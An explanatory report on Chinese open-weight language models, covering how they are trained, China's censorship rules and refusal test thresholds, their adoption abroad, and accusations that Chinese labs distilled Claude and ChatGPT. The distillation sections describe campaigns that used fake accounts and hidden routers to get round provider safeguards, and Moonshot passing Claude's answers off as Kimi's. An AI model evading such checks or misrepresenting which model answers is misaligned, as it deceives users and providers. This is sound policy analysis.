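# Chinese open-weight AI models: Western-style assistant values and domestic political censorship

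## How Chinese open-weight models are trained and what the content rules demand

Chinese open-weight models are AI language models that companies in China build and publish for anyone to download, run and modify. The best known are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data, and from closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's servers. Most leading American models are closed. Chinese developers usually publish the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can examine the finished model but have to infer what it was trained on.

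Chinese open-weight models treat everyday moral questions quite differently from politically sensitive ones. When asked whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages, DeepSeek-R1 weighs privacy, trust and the worry behind the question, much as ChatGPT does. But it usually declines in a sentence or two, or repeats the government's position, if asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters.

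Other Chinese models show the same split. In April 2026 a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Bratislava asked four of them forty questions about each of 37 countries and territories, and published the results in the institute's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). All four generally gave clear answers on subjects such as cuisine, geography and education, but often did not on politics. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then discussed the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Questions about Taiwan triggered this behaviour even on harmless subjects. Qwen began its answer about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Outright refusals are also common, and the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese models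 refuse far more often than Western ones.

Explanations differ for why one model combines Western-style assistant values with Chinese political censorship. American companies have accused Chinese developers of copying their models, which would explain the resemblance to Western assistants. Other possible explanations are that developers everywhere share text and methods, or that state influence extends beyond the refusals. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing where in training a model can acquire values and what Chinese law requires of developers at each of those points.

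### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer collects a huge amount of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain V3, the model from which it made R1.

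Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no consistent style of response. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions like it. It has also absorbed a great deal about what people think, roughly in proportion to what they wrote in the training data. Chinese censors remove many political discussions from the domestic internet before any developer collects them, and the developer may filter the data again. A base model can therefore lack information about an event, or give a one-sided account of it, even if no one trained it to refuse.

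Post-training follows pretraining and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer prepares example questions with the answers the model should give, then trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss is calculated only on the answer tokens. The model learns the patient, balanced tone that people now associate with AI assistants from these examples, and it learns refusals in the same way. The procedure does not distinguish safety rules from political ones, so examples of the assistant declining to discuss a Chinese leader train the model in the same way as examples of it declining to explain how to make a bomb.

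In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question instead of imitating a supplied one, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can score answers by checking the result. For tone, helpfulness and safety, the scorer is usually a second model trained on judgements about which of two answers is better. DeepSeek used both kinds of scorer for R1, a "reasoning model" that writes out its working before it answers. Rounds aimed at reasoning came first, and a final round rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer decides what counts as harmless, and a company answerable to Chinese regulators has reason to define it differently from one in California.

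Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its common form it is supervised fine-tuning with a different author, since the teacher writes the example answers that people would otherwise have to write. The student's task is to make the teacher's answer as probable as possible, one token at a time. Let x be the question, let y₁, y₂, …, y_T be the tokens of the teacher's answer, and let θ stand for the student's parameters. Training looks for the θ that maximises

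log p_θ(y | x) = Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T,

averaged over all the questions in the training set. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, once it has seen the question and the teacher's answer up to that point. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1. If an adjustment lifts the last figure to 0.5, the answer becomes twice as probable, and the student has moved a step closer to its teacher.

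The negative of that quantity, averaged over all the answers the teacher might give to a question, equals the teacher's entropy (the randomness of its answers) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can only reduce the divergence. With enough data and a large enough student, the two models would answer alike on the kinds of questions in the training set, but the formula does not guarantee this for other kinds. If a developer distils only mathematics, the objective puts no direct pressure on the student to reproduce the teacher's views on marriage or Tibet, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does so anyway.

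A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher chose. An outsider copying a closed model generally has only the text to train on. DeepSeek also used text, although the teacher was its own model. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on about 800,000 examples made using R1. These R1-Distill models are useful to researchers because it is publicly known which model was the teacher, which is unusual.

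### The Interim Measures

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in April 2023 and issued the final measures jointly with six other central bodies on 10 July. They took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a full English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

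Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that runs from prosperity, democracy and civility to patriotism, honesty and friendliness. An American assistant could endorse most of the twelve as written. The list of banned content in the same clause is more restrictive. It covers incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to national security or to the nation's image, separatism, and anything that undermines national unity or social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". A truthful account of June 1989 could violate several of these bans, since the clause makes no exception for accurate statements.

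The next clause of Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health when they design algorithms, choose training data and optimise the model. American developers train their models for much the same thing. A Qwen model's refusal to write a sexist joke is therefore evidence of American influence only if one can rule out this Chinese legal duty as the cause. The list omits sexual orientation, however, so the anti-discrimination duty in the Measures does not explain a tolerant answer on that subject.

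Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this has become a licensing process in which public chatbots wait for approval. Under Article 14, a provider that later discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, report it, and correct the fault by measures such as further training of the model. Because the duty to correct the fault applies to the model itself, blocking the offending sentence on the website would satisfy only the requirement to stop the content.

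The Measures apply more narrowly than many foreign accounts suggest. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Access through an API, which lets other software call the model, still counts as a service. Based on their wording, the Measures do not seem to cover uploading model weights to an American website. But this exemption makes little difference to a company that also runs a chatbot in China, because its model has to pass the assessment anyway.

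The government describes the aims of the rules in broader terms than censorship. Article 1 lists promoting the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI, preserving "national security and the societal public interest", and protecting the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this pairing as a guide to official thinking and argues that Beijing accepts that the two aims can conflict but insists on both. On that reading, the government is deliberately pursuing both aims when it encourages companies to give their models away and requires them to prevent certain answers.

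The Measures are still interim after more than three years. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited them as the basis for filings on 20 November 2026, in its two-monthly notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had accepted filings for 1,245 services. Another 955 applications, which call a model that someone else has already filed, had completed a lighter registration with local offices. CEIAS gives the totals for November 2025 as 611 and 306.

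Changes are planned, but none had replaced the Measures by then. China has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted on 4 November. The day before, an official of the state planning agency had promised faster legislation, with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes for supervised trials. A revision of the older, broader rules on internet information is further along. The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) was open for comment until 2 August 2026, and it places the leadership of the Communist Party and the core socialist values at the head of all internet services. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a new section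 on "intelligent information services" would cover the labelling of AI-generated content and forbid the use of algorithms to disrupt public opinion online. These plans point to more regulation of the same kind, with no sign of looser political requirements.

### The test a model has to pass

A technical standard, rather than the Measures themselves, sets out how a company shows that its model upholds socialist values. The government issued the current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025 and brought it into force on 1 November that year. This report cites its English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). An earlier document, TC260-003, had served the same purpose since February 2024 and applied when DeepSeek released R1. The drafters of the 2025 standard include police and cybersecurity institutes, several universities, and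 companies that would have to comply with it, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the content banned by Article 4. Nine concern discrimination. The rest deal with commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, with harm to individuals, and with unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company preparing for assessment builds several sets of test material around this list.

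| What the company prepares | Minimum size | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None; it serves for filtering and spot checks |
| General content questions, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | At least 90 percent of sampled answers free of any listed risk |
| Questions the model must refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | 500 questions, updated monthly | Refuse at least 95 percent |
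| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions, updated monthly | Refuse no more than 5 percent |

Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. When they draw exactly 300 from each, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. For the general bank, they check at least 1,000 answers by hand and another 1,000 automatically. An appendix marked "for reference" contains these procedures and the refusal thresholds. The 90 percent figure also appears in the body of the standard as a requirement.

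The must-answer bank has to include questions on China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least twenty on each. A model that refused every question about China would therefore fail. The company has to teach it to answer questions about Chinese politics while avoiding the eight forbidden categories, and the easiest way to do both is to have it repeat the official position. This would explain why these models so often give a stock reply, which this literature calls a template answer, instead of simply refusing. Nobody outside the companies knows which questions go in which bank. CEIAS points out that the harmless questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them, so a model can stay under the 5 percent limit and still refuse many innocent questions on related subjects.

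The rules cover training as well as the final test. Before collecting text from a source, a company must sample it, and must not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes political, discriminatory and commercial risks. The company samples the text again after collecting it, then filters everything that remains. In a later check of the training data, at least 96 percent of a hand-inspected sample must be clean. A company that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the rules give no ratio. The people who write or label examples for safety training follow separate rules, which should cover all 31 risks, and a reviewer approves every item. To fix problems that appear after the service launches, the State Administration for Market Regulation recommends fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

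Political requirements thus apply to every stage of training described above, starting with the collection of web pages. This makes it harder to trace the censorship to a single source, because a developer who followed the standard faithfully would have left traces in both the pretraining data and the post-training. But the editors at CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the translation, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced amid cutthroat competition and rapid releases. If companies cut corners, they will probably do so when screening the pretraining data, because screening trillions of tokens is expensive and a regulator can sample a model's outputs far more easily than it can judge the contents of the training set.

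### Filters on the service and behaviour in the weights

A company that hosts a chatbot can add controls outside the model. It can check a question against a list of keywords before the model receives it, run a second program over the answer before the user reads it, and place hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of every conversation. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw it begin to answer a political question, then erase the text and replace it with an apology, because a filter was overriding the model. The standard requires service providers to screen what users type with keywords and classifiers, and to cut off those who persist with forbidden material.

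Someone who downloads the R1 weights and runs them on their own computers gets only the parameters, without DeepSeek's keyword list or its second program, and writes any system prompt themselves. If the model still refuses to discuss Tiananmen, the refusal is in the weights and came from some stage of training. According to CEIAS's summary, the *R1dacted* study ran R1 locally and found that the censorship persisted. Webster likewise describes the models as having a degree of political discipline built in at release.

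The wording of the standard suggests why. The 90 percent requirement applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as original content that comes directly from the model without further processing, so a company cannot meet it by putting a strict filter in front of a model that would otherwise fail. The limits on refusals likewise apply to the model itself, and a different chapter covers the screening of users' messages. A company that has trained its model to pass would need to produce and maintain a second one if it wanted to publish an uncensored version abroad. The Measures do not appear to forbid that, but it costs money, and a Chinese company might well expect trouble at home if its uncensored model became famous. Webster observes that the government could stop releases of weights altogether "through legal or other means", and firms presumably take the non-legal means into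 account.

This argument about incentives does not show what any particular company did, but it affects how to read the evidence, because much published testing goes through apps or third-party services. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and warns that some hosts may add system prompts or run modified versions. Its results show what an OpenRouter customer would see, but they cannot by themselves establish how training shaped the weights of Kimi or DeepSeek. Tests on downloaded weights are better evidence of that, and other researchers can repeat them even after the company has changed its website.

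For models that run on phones, the standard requires a security module on the device, with a keyword library that updates automatically whenever the phone goes online. This is the only case in which the filter comes with the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted three such phone services among the 133 it accepted in September and October 2026. A developer outside China who downloads Qwen from a public website does not get this module.

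### Who uses them outside China

There are many such developers. Hugging Face, an American website, is the main place where people publish and download open models. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41 percent. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, which ifeng cites, put it at 17.1 percent, just ahead of the American share of 15.8 percent. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two figures presumably count different things. Download counts are a rough measure at best, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same files and each request adds to the total.

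Qwen has far more downloads than Google's or Meta's models, even when all three are counted the same way. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but Alibaba's figure covers all platforms and the other two cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, puts the like-for-like 2026 figure for Qwen at about 2.045 billion, nearly five times Google's.

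Derivative counts are probably a better measure of influence than download counts. A derivative is a model made by adapting an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it for legal work in Korean. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, against 82,506 for Google's models, with around 200 new ones appearing every day during the first seven months of 2026. Each Qwen derivative starts from Alibaba's weights and keeps whatever refusals and opinions they contain, unless the new training happens to remove them. The company that offers the final product may not mention that it is based on Qwen.

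South Korean developers have taken up Chinese models quickly. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a local think tank's study of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, up from 22 percent in 2025 and 1.2 percent in 2023, and nearly all of those were built on Qwen. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in such news, but the figures come from Korean researchers and the Korean press.

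Many customers pay a host to run the model instead of downloading it. In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American ones 9.17 trillion, according to the Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). This ratio is a poor measure of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price and its figures exclude the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American businesses had also begun to switch. Lim and Wen write that the models appeal to developing countries because of their low cost, the freedom to modify them, and because they could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

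Censorship has not deterred the adoption of Chinese models abroad, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). When the search company Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in 2023, commentators had considered political restrictions a nearly certain handicap for any Chinese model abroad. But most buyers want code, translations or customer service, and may never ask a question that the censorship affects.

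## The view that their general values were copied from American models

The simplest explanation for a Chinese model that talks like ChatGPT is that its developer trained it on answers from ChatGPT or another American assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have produced a good deal of evidence of such copying. But they object to the copying of skills, because they think competitors obtained the ability to write software and solve problems without paying for the research behind it.

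Chinese models could have learned skills from American models without also acquiring their moral outlook. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a model trained on another model's answers might absorb its values too. The copying view thus combines three claims that need separate evidence: that Chinese developers trained on American models' answers, that doing so made their models more capable, and that it gave the models their general values.

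### How values could travel with the answers

The case for the copying view rests on how much an assistant's answers convey besides information. Suppose a mother writes that her fifteen-year-old daughter has just told her she is gay, and asks how to tell the girl's father. A typical American assistant would suggest first asking the daughter whether she wants him to know. It would treat the father's possible anger, not the daughter's sexuality, as the problem. Such an answer assumes, without stating any moral principle, that a teenager has some right to privacy and that being gay needs no cure.

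A developer might collect this answer only because it is clear and kind, but a student model trained on it learns the answer's assumptions as well as its advice.

Such assumptions also appear in technical answers. Asked for a program that guesses customers' sex from their first names, the teacher might write the code and add a comment that it would be better to ask them. Its answer to a question about sleeping pills includes a warning about alcohol and a suggestion to see a doctor. Another assistant might cite the law on personal data when refusing to help a man track his former girlfriend's phone. If the teacher instead cites her safety and consent, the student learns that reason along with the refusal.

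A student model uses the same parameters to produce all of its answers. Over a million examples, making it considerate in general probably takes less adjustment than making it considerate about each subject separately. If so, it will also be considerate when answering questions that nobody put to the teacher, which would not happen if it had only memorised the teacher's answers. The copying view depends on this generalisation, which researchers have since tested in controlled experiments.

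Reproducing a teacher's sentences is only one way to learn from it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a teacher's output: writing new training material, supplying written-out reasoning, cleaning data the developer already has, and grading the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Grading could pass on values even if the student never saw a word the teacher wrote. Developers usually penalise the student for moving too far from where it started. With that penalty, the student scores best by giving each answer y to a question x a probability of

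p\*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where p₀ is the student's probability before this stage, r is the grader's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the student is equally likely to give either of two answers, Claude grades them 8 and 7, and β is 0.5. After ideal training, the higher-graded answer is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. If it earned the extra point by speaking more respectfully of a divorced woman, the student has acquired a preference of Claude's, and a search of the training data for Claude's sentences would find nothing. In practice the developer writes the grading instructions, and instructions about working code leave little room for a grader's views on divorce.

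Copying can also be indirect. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. A company's model could therefore inherit traits from American models even if the company never used an American service.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI made its accusation shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from another Washington research institute, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported from Bloomberg. In passages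 published in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically.

Anthropic has published much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the activities of seven laboratories. An exchange is one request and Claude's response to it.

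| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | What it used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding, use of software tools |
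| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording political material |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Cleaning up copied reasoning, judging outputs |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | New answers to its own users' conversations, judging outputs |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two Alibaba figures should not be added together. The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with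 Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then turned the transcripts into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent conversations between their own models and users to Claude and trained on its replies. If values were copied, it was most likely through these conversations, because real users ask about more than code. But many of the sessions came through programming tools, so everyday moral questions were probably a small part of them.

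Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and uses its February announcement to argue for the export controls on chips that it has long supported. It attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence" based on internet addresses, request metadata and matches with the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders cannot check the account records. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA supported the accusation in an advisory published on 8 September 2026, which named six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies dated the activity to at least late 2024 and said the copied models included versions of GPT,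 Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

The evidence is strongest for 2026, too late to explain the models that made Chinese AI famous. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February held between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with about 6.4 billion tokens in all of R1's supervised fine-tuning data, and concludes that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger than that dataset. This is wrong for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. Anthropic gives no dates for those exchanges, and they may all have come after R1's release.

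### Claude's help with political answers

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to generate "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic does not specify whether Claude rephrased the questions or wrote evasive answers to them, or how many of the 150,000 exchanges were of this kind.

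If Anthropic is right about the purpose, an American model wrote some of the training material for DeepSeek's censorship, which complicates the idea that DeepSeek took its models' Western-style values from America and made the censorship at home. The political judgement would still have been Chinese, because DeepSeek's staff would have decided what counted as safe, with Claude following their instructions. Showing that a training example came from Claude therefore does not establish whose values it teaches.

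A developer that can ask Claude for politically acceptable wording could just as easily ask for advice that follows traditional Chinese family ethics, but Anthropic does not report any requests like that. If the copied answers carried American assumptions about family life, DeepSeek may have left them in because it had no particular reason to remove them.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

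Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues cite this as anecdotal evidence consistent with OpenAI's allegation. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on ChatGPT's answers, some of those answers would have included ChatGPT's name for itself, and V3 would have learned to repeat it.

However, a model can learn to give the wrong name without its developer deliberately copying another model, because people have posted enormous numbers of ChatGPT conversations online. A base model trained on those pages learns that the answer to a question such as "Which model are you?" usually mentions OpenAI, and the finished assistant may say the same unless post-training includes enough examples with the right name. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation in a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The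 company says that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A model that calls itself Claude could have learned the name in the same way, although Claude's conversations are probably less common on the web.

Both explanations predict that a model will get its own name wrong, so the mistake is little help in deciding between them. It may even count slightly against deliberate copying, because a developer who collects a teacher model's answers can find and delete every mention of OpenAI with a simple text search. A model can also get its name wrong without having learned much from ChatGPT.

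When a company hosts a model on its own servers, the answers may come from an American model instead. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's responses as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from programming tools such as Claude Code. A Moonshot customer who asked Kimi its name at the time and got the answer "Claude" may have been talking to Claude, and a researcher who surveyed Kimi's values through Moonshot's servers could have measured Claude's by mistake. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

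### The replies from China

DeepSeek gave its most specific reply during peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, was trained on web data, including any AI-written text already there. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the paper also says the data could have unintentionally included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models.

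This denial leaves much of the claim about values unanswered because it concerns only reasoning examples, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. R1's answers to everyday questions were probably shaped more by other material. According to DeepSeek's own description, quoted by Stanford CRFM, R1 reused non-reasoning data from V3's supervised fine-tuning. If answers by an American model influenced what R1 tells people about marriage or sexuality, they were most likely in that data. DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books does not cover this data either, because it is about pretraining. Outsiders cannot inspect the data because DeepSeek has not published it. A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author presents in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, faulted the Nature paper for its opaque account of the training data.

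The other companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and in June Alibaba did not immediately respond to the Global Times. In that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was widely used across the industry. Three months later Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies that had trained on Claude's answers.

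China's government has rejected the accusations more than once. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that its embassy in Washington denied them in spring 2026, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The Ministry of Commerce issued a statement that summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released on 16 July. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry flatly rejected the accusation while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objects to fake accounts and breaches of its terms. Whether a developer had permission to use another model's answers matters to courts and trade officials,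 but it doesn't change what a student model learns from them.

Some Chinese engineers have been more candid. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that unauthorised distillation is widespread.

### From copied skills to copied values

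Some evidence suggests that copying improved the models' skills, though no one has measured by how much. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. CNAS cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved results on particular benchmarks. CNAS also argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on a method that did not work. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American answers, but CNAS points out that outsiders lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. In an April 2026 memo quoted by Defense One (2026), the White House said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

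The American companies and officials who accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models offer no support for the view that general values were copied, and some of what they say seems to contradict it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as replicating a model's "knowledge and capabilities". The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse "do not transfer" to a model distilled without its permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, warned that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

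A model trained on the answers of another, its "teacher", could pick up much of the teacher's outlook without its safeguards. Claude's refusal to help with a nerve agent appears only when someone asks about one. A developer who wants programming skills has no reason to ask, and would probably discard any refusals as useless for training. Some of Anthropic's protections are separate programs that monitor requests, and a student model cannot learn these from Claude's answers. But courtesy, caveats and moral assumptions are part of the ordinary answers that the developer keeps. If this is right, the student is more likely to learn the teacher's general manner than its outright refusals and the reasons given for them.

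Timing is a bigger problem for the copying view. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models including Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, both from 2023, were closer in their values to American than to Chinese survey respondents. The security agencies describe systematic copying only from late 2024 onward. Developers could have used ChatGPT's answers earlier without anyone recording it, since OpenAI launched the chatbot in November 2022. But for those models the copying is a guess, and using the resemblance in values as evidence for it would assume that copying caused the resemblance, which is what the copying view is supposed to prove.

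Haslett and colleagues also point out that copying would explain how the values reached China but not why American models had them. They suggest that the large share of English text on the web and training assistants to be harmless both contributed. Chinese developers had access to the same web and published methods, so their models could have developed similar values without being trained on answers from ChatGPT or Claude.

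## The view that those values come from shared text and shared training methods

DeepSeek could have copied its models' values from an American model that had learned them from the English-language web. Haslett and colleagues object that copying cannot explain why American models had these values in the first place, since the first model in a chain of copying had no assistant to copy. But where a value began is a separate question from how a particular model acquired it. A Brazilian child speaks Portuguese because her parents do, even though the language began in Portugal.

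The objection still supports the shared-text view in one respect, because the first American assistants got these values from web text and post-training, without a teacher model. Chinese developers had the same web and the published methods, but not the people American companies hired to write and judge example answers. Whether the view is right therefore depends on how much those people contributed to the values, and on whether their work reached China in some other form.

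### The English-language web

English accounted for 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common language, for 6 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Haslett and colleagues report that about half of web text is in English, based on figures from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this. Google, Hugging Face and others have built pretraining datasets from the archive. Chinese developers add Chinese text, in proportions they seldom publish, but a company that needs trillions of tokens can hardly avoid using English.

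English advice columnists usually disapprove of a father who slaps his son, so a base model that predicts their columns well has to make disapproval probable. If models learn values this way, the language of a question should affect the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave more weight to collective priorities and social norms when prompted in Chinese, and to individual needs when prompted in English. But post-training in two languages could produce the same pattern.

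Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, provide better evidence that pretraining leaves lasting preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word in the vocabulary. Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave more weight to words about individual goals, such as "freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

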